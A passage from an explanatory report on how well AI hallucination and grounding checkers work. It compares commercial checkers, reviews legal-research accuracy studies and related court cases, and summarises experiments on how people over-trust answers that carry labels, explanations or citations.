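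A better checker would therefore fix only part of the problem. Suppose that 3.8% of passed claims are unsupported, as in the earlier example, that 3% of the rest rely on a wrong or outdated document, and that 2% of those that remain are out of context. If we ignore unsupported claims that happen to be true, the share of passed claims that are right is 0.962 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 91.4%. A perfect checker would raise this to 95.1%, so more than half of the wrong claims would remain. This calculation doesn't include skipped sentences or missing facts.

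### What five commercial checkers test

Developers can buy a grounding check and build it into their own chatbot. The table compares five of these checks, based on Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, Vectara's *Hallucination Evaluation* and Bespoke Labs' MiniCheck product page.

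| Provider | Input | Output | Threshold | Stated limits | Error rates given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | answer or summary, sources, the question if there is one | grounded or ungrounded, with an optional explanation and rewrite | none given | English only | none |
| AWS | source (up to 100,000 characters), question (1,000), answer (5,000) | a grounding score and a relevance score | the customer sets it, from 0 to 0.99 | the basic version doesn't support conversation | none |
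| Google Cloud | answer (up to 4,096 tokens), up to 200 reference texts | overall support score, citations, optional score per sentence | 0.6 by default, for citations | treats each sentence as one claim | none |
| Vectara | summary and search results | a score from 0 to 1 | 0.5 suggested | compares only with the search results; 11 languages | none |
| Bespoke Labs | claim and document | a score from 0 to 1 | none given | none | 77.4% accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, no miss rate |

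None of the five gives a miss rate there. The benchmark results described earlier give some idea of it for the Vectara and Bespoke Labs checkers, but customers of the other three would have to measure it themselves.

Whoever applies the label would also have to choose what counts as a pass. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* requires customers to set a threshold score and lets them choose whether a failed check blocks the answer or only reports the failure. For conversation and reasoning, AWS suggests starting at 0.7 with the more advanced Standard tier. The basic Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, even a reasonable inference, so the same answer can get different scores in the two tiers. Two chatbots that both use AWS's check may therefore apply quite different standards.

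Vectara's suggested threshold of 0.5 is surprisingly low. The company says a score of 0.95 suggests a 95% chance that the summary contains no hallucination, however minor. If that is right, a summary that just passes has an even chance of containing one.

The other services' examples show how some of the problems in the library answer can arise in practice. Microsoft has a preview feature that rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. In one example, a user asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%, but the source gives 4.5% as of July 2024. The service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This correction omits the date, and if the rate has since risen to 5%, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Microsoft does advise customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, especially in fields like healthcare.

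Google's service skips sentences it classifies as not needing a check, and it reports which ones. In Google Cloud's example, it reasonably skips "Here is what I found" and gives the whole answer a support score of 0.99. But if a product showed users only the overall score, they couldn't tell that an important sentence, such as the one about Saturday, had been skipped.

Another of Google's examples contains a correct claim with the wrong citation, which may just be a slip in the documentation. The answer says the film *Titanic* came out in 1997, but a reader who followed the citation would find a passage about the film and the ship's sinking in 1912 that doesn't mention 1997. The date is in the other reference text, so the claim is supported, and the score is again 0.99.

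Amazon's relevance score comes closest to a test for missing facts, but it only measures whether the answer addresses the question. An answer that gives the hourly price and leaves out the deposit is still relevant. The service also processes long answers in chunks, and it marks the whole answer as relevant if it marks any one chunk as relevant.

Vectara notes that its score measures accuracy only against the search results, and Google Cloud defines grounding as agreement with the reference texts that the customer supplies. The providers can therefore fairly say that they never promised to check whether claims are true. Their narrower test is still useful. For example, a company that has already approved its own help pages mainly wants its chatbot to stick to them, and it has to correct any wrong page anyway.

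But the same companies also describe their checks more broadly. Google Cloud calls the support score an indication of "the overall accuracy of the response", and Microsoft suggests using its check to confirm that answers to academic questions are factually accurate. When Vectara launched its score, it said businesses could use generative AI in critical products "without being worried about exposure to liabilities" from hallucinations. Bespoke Labs advertises its model with the slogan "Hallucination-free answers demand verifiable grounding", just above the 77.4% accuracy figure.

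### Legal research tools and "hallucination-free" citations

The best-known test of a vendor's accuracy claims comes from legal research. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its assistant Lexis+ AI. In February 2024, an executive at its main competitor, Thomson Reuters, claimed that retrieving documents reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the products in *Hallucination-Free?* because, they wrote, the companies had published no clear evidence for such claims.

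They assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test. They then pasted each question into the products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) give these results in the published version of *Hallucination-Free?*:

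- Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%.
- Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 41% and hallucinated on about a third.
- Ask Practical Law AI, a narrower Thomson Reuters tool, was accurate on 19% and hallucinated on slightly more than a sixth. On the other 62%, it gave no useful answer or cited no sources.

Ask Practical Law AI has a hallucination rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI only because it gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with nearly half from each of the Thomson Reuters tools. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, so each had more chances to include a mistake.

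Some of the errors closely resemble those in the library answer. In response to a trial question that isn't part of the results, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion law standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case it linked to was real and still valid, and LexisNexis's own service for tracking later rulings showed a positive symbol next to it, but that case described *Casey* as it stood before 2022. In another answer, Lexis+ AI recited a Missouri law against camping on state land, using text from a case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down.

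A checker that compared these answers only with the retrieved passages might well pass both. Magesh and colleagues therefore use "grounded" in a stricter sense than computer scientists do, and require the cited source to be the law that applies. LexisNexis later worded its claim more carefully: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues point out that this promise covers little. A tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would count as free of hallucinations, because the case exists.

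The study also had problems. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) explains that the first version compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which isn't Thomson Reuters's general research tool. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the general tool three times, and granted it only after they released their first results. The company also said its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a review of the dispute.

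The tools were most accurate on the 22 questions with a false premise, so trick questions didn't cause the high rates. The grading was also fairly consistent. A fourth person graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85.4% of them.

### What tests and courts have found since

The 2024 figures are out of date because both companies have replaced the products tested. Later tests are more favourable to legal AI. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves its sources, had about the same hallucination rate as students without AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no retrieval, introduced more hallucinations.

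For *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI asked three legal tools and ChatGPT 200 research questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, with web search, scored 80%. All four did better than a group of practising lawyers working without generative AI. The legal tools led ChatGPT by 6 points on the quality of their sources.

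These scores don't show whether LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have solved the problem because, as Legal IT Insider pointed out in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the market leaders are missing from the comparison. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication, which could make the results look better than those of the market as a whole. Graders also gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers were wrong.

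Thomson Reuters now tests for the same kind of error that the Stanford researchers found. In Alexander (2026), *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, the head of reliability for the company's CoCounsel assistant writes that citing a real case for something it doesn't support can be more dangerous than citing an invented one, because the error is harder to spot. The company's benchmark distinguishes claims with partial support from claims whose support is in a different case. On 50 long tasks, lawyers preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer almost 40% of the time. The article doesn't give a rate for wrongly attributed claims, which a lawyer would need to decide how many citations to check.

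On 3 April 2026, an appeals court dealt with such errors in *United States v. Farris*. A court-appointed lawyer had filed briefs drafted with CoCounsel. The cases cited were real, but the court couldn't find some of the quotations in any relevant legal source, according to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The main brief also stated that the same court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, when it had upheld the increase. The lawyer had left the checking to staff, and the court ruled that citing real cases was no excuse, as LLRX reports. The court removed the lawyer from the appeal and denied payment for the work, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

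A text search of the cited cases would have exposed the false quotations, so even simple checks are still worth doing. The error about the sentence increase is harder to catch, because a checker would have to distinguish the court's decision from the defendant's argument. We can't tell from one set of briefs how often CoCounsel makes such errors.

### The Texas case over a stated hallucination rate

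Courts have mostly dealt with the lawyers who relied on AI, but in 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with a company over its accuracy claims. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying it with patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The state's investigation found that this and similar figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, according to the attorney general's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). The press release doesn't give the state's own estimate of the rate.

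The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the rate was wrong. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its rate accurately. It also complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement, and pointed out in a statement covered by Healthcare Dive that the agreement was not a financial settlement.

The five-year agreement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the software. Explaining the figures matters because a rate like this depends on what counts as severe and on whether the 100,000 are sentences, summaries or patients.

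To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe hallucination, an auditor would need to find no severe hallucinations in a random sample of about 300,000. If a checker with a 30% miss rate screened the summaries first and people reviewed only the ones it flagged, the sample would need to be about 430,000.

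## Do people trust checked answers too much?

People often trust a checked answer too much when the check comes with an explanation. In several experiments, participants accepted more wrong answers after reading an AI's reasons than after reading the source text. Researchers use the term *over-reliance* for accepting a wrong AI output that a person could have caught by checking it themselves. There is less evidence about a "verified" mark with no explanation, and the harm it does depends on how carefully people would have checked without it.

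### A second AI's verdict

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran the experiment that most resembles a product with a built-in checker. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. The last group saw an explanation from a second AI, which the instructions described as a different AI that would check the answer.

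| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Second AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

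The two rows of estimates are calculated from the rows above them because the paper gives the detection rate for wrong answers only in a chart. An accepted right answer counts towards both acceptance and accuracy, an accepted wrong answer counts only towards acceptance, and a rejected wrong answer counts only towards accuracy. The gap between acceptance and accuracy is therefore the number of wrong answers accepted minus the number rejected. In the last column, accuracy is 5.7 points below acceptance, so for every 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, people accepted about 18 of the wrong answers and rejected about 12.

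People were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers with the second AI than with either kind of source text. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, because people with the second AI also accepted nearly all the right answers. A study that measured only overall accuracy would have found no clear harm.

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if the answering AI were better. If 10% of its answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the group with the second AI would have had the highest overall accuracy, about 92%, compared with 89% for the group with the full article. But about 6% of the answers accepted by people with the second AI would have been wrong, twice the share for people with the full article.

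Participants did not notice any of this. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgments and gave similar trust ratings to the material they had used, whether article, paragraphs or explanation. But the explanation raised trust in the AI that had written the answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accept more answers may infer that the AI is accurate, and then examine its next answers less closely.

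The harm occurred mainly in longer answers. For short facts such as a study's location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the second AI accepted far more answers than the other groups and were less accurate than people with the full article. This comparison was exploratory, but the result makes sense because a summary takes more work to check and an explanation lets people skip that work.

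The main limitation is that the second AI was prompted to "justify why this answer is appropriate", so it wasn't a neutral checker, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. A real checker such as MiniCheck-7B catches most unsupported claims, so its users would see wrong answers endorsed much less often. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when a supposed checker supports an error, but not how many errors would reach the users of a real product.

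The participants were also paid members of the public with no stake in the data, and those who saw the explanation couldn't open the article. Professionals might check more carefully. But the analysis excluded articles for which participants had hardly looked at the material provided, and real users often don't look at all.

### Explanations that are wrong

Earlier work had found a similar pattern with a model that was meant to give correct answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, using a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, was given ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and explained whether the claim was true. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

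| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, readers did worse than people who saw only the claim. Some said they found the explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. Readers who spotted a wrong explanation mostly did so because it contradicted itself. That clue is probably less useful today, because newer models contradict themselves less often.

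Adding the passages to the explanation didn't solve the problem. People took about as long as those who had only the passages, so they apparently read them, but their accuracy on ChatGPT's mistakes was only 43%, compared with 54% for the passages-only group. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be chance. Showing arguments for both sides significantly reduced over-reliance, but it also lowered accuracy when ChatGPT's usual explanation would have been right.

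Across all claims, however, people who read explanations were about as accurate as those who read passages (74% and 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. A current model would be wrong less often. If ChatGPT had been right 95% of the time and readers had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. Explanations can therefore make people more accurate on average but worse at catching the remaining errors.

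*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a real AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind. The fact-checker searches the web for evidence about a sentence, reasons about each claim in it and gives a verdict. Unlike a checker that compares a claim with one document, it tests whether the claim is true. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without AI. A typical person would therefore have been more accurate overall by copying every verdict.

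The researchers then showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of about 72 people. They focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, and where it was right only about 60% of the time:

| What people saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% accurate | 61.5% accurate |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
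| Verdict only | significantly better than no output | lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence score | significantly better | significantly worse |
| Verdict, evidence and reasoning | 86% | significantly worse |

The verdict on its own, which is the closest match to a "verified" mark, did no clear harm. This is the best evidence against assuming that every label causes over-reliance, but it isn't strong evidence that labels are safe, because a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups of this size. Some of the fact-checker's wrong verdicts also rejected accurate sentences, so these results don't isolate the effect of missed errors.

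People over-relied on verdicts that came with reasoning or a score, even though Jain and colleagues had warned them in several places that the output could be misleading. Practice didn't remove the problem. In a later round, people from the same pool were much more accurate than before when working without help, but seeing the full output with the confidence score made them significantly less accurate on the difficult sentences.

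### Citations that people don't open

A citation lets readers check an answer, but it can also raise trust among people who never use it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random web addresses taken from other people's questions.

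People gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations did not clearly raise trust more than one. Each citation appeared only as a number, and people had to hold the mouse over it to see the address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%), so for the rest they had no way to tell a relevant citation from a random one.

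This makes the lower trust in random citations a bit puzzling. Either the few people who looked at them became much more distrustful, or the groups differed by chance. The statistics may understate the role of chance, because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten.

People who looked at a citation also tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doubt leads people to check. Checking could also lead to doubt, since a random web address is a good reason to distrust an answer. When people had looked at random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 and 7.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

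In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared two answers of different quality, then saw the same pair again with explanations added. Showing where the information came from raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants' trust didn't always match the quality of the answers.

Sources can also help people avoid errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits the DeepMind result, where quoted evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Quoted evidence probably had a different effect from the random citations because it shows readers the relevant words, whereas a bare citation number leaves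 them to look up the source.

### Scores, highlights and warnings

The largest direct test of confidence scores and source labels, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), had 5,151 participants. Each participant saw one right or wrong chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate people thought the answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot. This effect disappeared after people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the indicator.

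The small effects suggest that a label on a single answer doesn't stop people from using their own judgment. But the experiment measured opinions about a screenshot, not whether people acted on a wrong answer or looked for a better source. It also didn't test people who had already seen hundreds of labels, nearly all on correct answers.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". The word "verified" could presumably give the same impression.

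Even a score that people understand may not help them much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found in an experiment that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. This matters for checkers because many of their errors have high scores, as GPT-6 Sol's did on the RAGTruth answers.

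Highlighting individual passages gives readers more information than a single score for the whole answer. According to Warren and colleagues, one study found that colouring parts of an answer by their estimated factuality made it easier for people to judge its accuracy, and also raised their trust. In another study, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. Checkers have a similar trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

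A warning can prompt people to check an answer without showing where the errors are. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over, reported in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*. Half saw screenshots of ordinary chatbot answers. The others saw the same answers with source labels and a note that the answer might be incomplete and was worth checking.

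| | Ordinary answer | With labels and note |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (out of 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (out of 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (out of 7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened the optional source information | 27% | 42% |

The increase in intention to verify was statistically significant but small. The intention to rely on the answer didn't change significantly, and neither did the share of people who opened the source information, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The trial can't show whether the warning would help anyone catch an error, because it didn't include deliberately wrong answers. The labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A". Yu and colleagues tested them only together with the note, so the labels alone might even have raised trust.

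### Sentences without a flag

When a product flags some sentences, readers may assume that the others are correct. The best-known evidence comes from a study of political news headlines, *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), which put warnings on some of the false ones. People found those headlines less believable, but they rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than the control group did, which saw no warnings. In a second experiment, about which headlines people would share, the effect disappeared when some true headlines were marked "verified", presumably because unmarked headlines then looked unchecked instead of approved.

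In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified most of the false headlines, but seeing its fact-checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

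These results may not carry over directly to checked answers. Fact-checkers can't review every headline, so a missing warning is only weak evidence that a headline is accurate. A missing flag is more informative when a product checks every sentence. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a pass lowers the chance that a claim is unsupported from 10% to 3.8%, so readers are right to trust unflagged sentences somewhat more. It would still be a mistake to treat 3.8% as zero, or to extend the same trust to sentences the checker skipped, such as "Saturday should be no problem!" in the library answer.

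The effect could also be stronger for AI answers than for news. Many people already have an opinion about a political headline, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer, so the marks on the page are one of the few ways they can judge whether it's right.

The closest evidence from AI answers is a single case. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for their own work. One of them had received invented quotations before, so she looked up a quotation in the original paper and found both parts of it there. She then accepted the next two quotations without checking them. The successful check had made unchecked text more credible to her, and a row of "verified" marks might have the same effect on a larger scale.

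### Who checks anyway

Most people say they check AI answers at least sometimes. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66% of employees rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since people can check some answers and use others unchecked.

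What people do is more informative than what they say. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. A button opened a web search, people could use any other source they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. (Some of those 63 asked the chatbot follow-up questions or consulted another AI.)

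People were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Checking depended mainly on the person, and people with more trust in chatbots checked less. Believing that a question was hard for the chatbot made people check more, but often misled them into rejecting correct answers. Yazan and colleagues also found that people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its tone was friendly, with emojis and enthusiastic phrases, than when it was neutral. Users may therefore respond to the tone of a checked answer as well as to its label.

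Visiting more websites didn't predict better accuracy, but using other AI tools did. This is probably due more to the choice of questions than to web search in general. The researchers chose questions on which search results conflict, and used the most common misleading result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so someone who looked it up might have found a page that confirmed the error.

The 16 academic researchers in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues had more reason to be careful, and nine said they didn't trust language models. They still weighed the effort of checking against its value. Six noticed inaccuracies and ignored them, for instance when an answer named the wrong version of GPT-4 but the version didn't matter for the task. Several put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, which is sensible as long as they remember what they haven't checked. Only two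 of the 16 used Gemini, and neither used its double-check feature.

### When a checker makes readers worse off

None of these experiments varied how often a real checker misses errors, so they can't show whether people would be more careful with a worse checker. They do suggest measuring how often people still catch an error after a checker has passed it.

Suppose a careful reader catches 74% of wrong claims without a checker, as the people with the full article did in the CSIRO experiment. Now add a checker with miss rate $m$. If the reader rejects 95% of the wrong claims that it flags and a share $v$ of those that it passes, the total share caught is

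$$0.95\,(1-m) + v\,m.$$

The table shows this total for three miss rates, depending on how much the reader goes on checking passed claims:

| Miss rate | Checks as carefully as before | Catches half as many as before | Stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 89% | 86% |
| 30% | 89% | 78% | 67% |
| 60% | 82% | 60% | 38% |

With a 10% miss rate, the reader is better off than the original 74% even without any further checking. With a 30% miss rate, close to MiniCheck-7B's benchmark average, the reader is worse off after losing more than about two thirds of their usual vigilance. With a 60% miss rate, even a modest loss of vigilance leaves the reader worse off. The real totals are probably lower, because the errors that checkers miss often closely resemble the source and are likely to be hard for people to spot too.

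By contrast, a reader who examines only one answer in ten, and catches 74% of the errors in those answers, catches about 7% of all errors. With a checker that misses 30% of errors, the same reader would catch about 67% by heeding its flags, even without doing any other checking. A "verified" mark is therefore more likely to help a casual user than someone whose job is to read every source, such as a lawyer checking citations or a nurse checking a patient summary.

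## What reduces or bounds missed errors?

A careful reader gains from a checker only if it misses few errors. Developers can lower the miss rate in several ways, but nearly all of them cause more false alarms or take more money or time. Some errors will still get through, so developers also need a way to limit or at least measure them.

### Training on harder examples

Small checkers do badly on claims that take several steps to check, and few of their training examples are of this kind. Seo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to make more of them:

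1. Extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs" from the article on computers.
2. Ask a question about it, such as "What is a computer program?"
3. Answer the question from another article, and repeat until there is a list of facts, each with the articles that support it.
4. Write a statement that combines the facts. For an unsupported version, remove some of the articles or change a detail in the statement.

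They trained one 8-billion-parameter model on 57,000 examples from ANLI alone, and another, ClearCheck, on the same data plus 25,200 of the new examples. Here are the macro F1 scores on ClearFacts:

| Source of the items | ANLI only | ClearCheck | o1 with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 80.8 | 81.1 | 85.4 |
| SciFact | 86.5 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| CoverBench | 58.5 | 66.0 | 75.1 |
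| Hover | 75.6 | 81.0 | 85.3 |

The new examples closed about half of the gap to o1 on CoverBench and Hover. The gain on Hover was to be expected, because Hover, like the new examples, combines facts from Wikipedia articles. The gain on CoverBench is more encouraging, because its financial tables look little like the training data. But the new examples hardly helped with the more ordinary claims in LLM-AggreFact. In a later comparison on six of that benchmark's datasets, *InFi-Check* reports an average macro F1 of 79.4 for ClearCheck, slightly below MiniCheck-7B's 81.4.

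ClearCheck can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This didn't make it more accurate, but it lets people see where a verdict went wrong. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a much larger effect on accuracy for a model with 1 billion parameters, which scored 78.1% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact with a reasoning step and 57.5% without one. Reasoning isn't essential for a small checker, though, because the MiniCheck models with 355 million parameters score over 72% without it. ThinknCheck also beat MiniCheck-7B's 77.4%, but it had an advantage because its training examples came from LLM-AggreFact.

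*InFi-Check* trains models to detect errors and identify their kind. Language models wrote summaries of news and Wikipedia articles, and other models checked every sentence against the article. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then inserted an error of a chosen kind, such as a swapped name or two events in the wrong order. The resulting model, InFi-Checker, has two versions, each with 8 billion parameters. For each sentence it gives the evidence, a verdict, the kind of error, an explanation and a correction.

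The test set has 519 summaries made in the same way from other articles, 267 of them with an inserted error. The paper reports that InFi-Checker catches 91% to 93% of the errors, compared with at most 60% for large models given one example. But these figures count an error as caught only if the model names the right kind. A model that correctly flags a wrong date but calls it a wrong name gets no credit. The gap is much smaller for plain detection:

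| Checker | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| InFi-Checker, Llama version | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| InFi-Checker, Qwen version | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 6.0% |

More than half of GPT-4o's misses came from reversed links between two events. It passed 18 of the 30 summaries with this error, while each version of InFi-Checker passed one.

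InFi-Checker's advantage is smaller on naturally occurring errors. On FRANK, a set of human-labelled summaries, its two versions score 79% and 81% balanced accuracy, compared with 76% to 78% for the three large models and 71% for MiniCheck-7B. On the six LLM-AggreFact datasets, the Qwen version averages 83.7 macro F1, slightly above MiniCheck-7B, but the Llama version averages only 77.5. Much of InFi-Checker's performance therefore seems specific to the artificial errors it was trained on, as with FactCC.

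The detailed output seems to limit this problem. The Qwen model's average on the six datasets fell from 74 to about 70 when it was trained on the same examples with only "hallucinated" or "no error" as labels. However, producing the detail takes time. InFi-Checker takes 34 to 38 seconds and costs just under a cent per summary, while MiniCheck-7B checks a sentence in a fraction of a second.

### Raising the threshold

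A developer can catch more errors with an existing checker by requiring a higher score for a pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the checker passed 795. Of these, 195 scored below 0.9, including 18 of the 30 missed errors. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 has this effect:

| Threshold | Missed errors (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Unsupported among passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
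| 0.5 | 30 | 135 | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 312 | 2.0% |

The higher threshold catches 18 more errors and wrongly flags 177 more supported claims. That is worthwhile if a missed error does at least ten times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible for drug doses but probably not for film trivia. If 300 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same change would catch 54 more errors and raise 138 more false alarms, so it would be worthwhile if a missed error were about 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. The best threshold therefore depends on how often the writing system makes mistakes and on how much harm missed errors and false alarms do.

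Real scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to catch an unsupported claim that scores 0.99 would often also reject a large share of supported claims.

A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another because the errors differ. Suppose a developer tunes a checker on search answers, where most unsupported claims have nothing to do with the retrieved page and score below 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 catches nearly all of them. If the developer then uses the same checker and threshold on summaries, most errors pass, because a typical one is more like the sentence about the library's donor, which scored 0.71.

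Tuning a checker on the right kind of text solves this, but it takes a lot of labels. If a checker misses 5 of 50 unsupported claims in a labelled sample, its true miss rate could be from about 3% to 22%. When 10% of claims are unsupported, finding 50 of them requires labelling about 500 claims.

### Splitting claims into single facts

Splitting a sentence into atomic facts produced small and inconsistent gains in the *MiniCheck* tests, although it should make an error harder to overlook. Five of the eight checkers improved, by 0.1 to 1.2 points of balanced accuracy, and three got worse, by 1.4 to 3.3 points. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and MiniCheck-FT5 lost 1.4.

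One reason may be that splitting a sentence into facts creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported facts and misses 30% of unsupported ones, and one flag is enough to fail a sentence. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 14% of supported sentences with three facts each. It will miss a three-fact sentence with one wrong fact about 27% of the time, slightly less than 30%, because it sometimes wrongly flags one of the two correct facts. Whether splitting works better than checking the whole sentence depends on how often the checker misses a wrong fact among correct ones.

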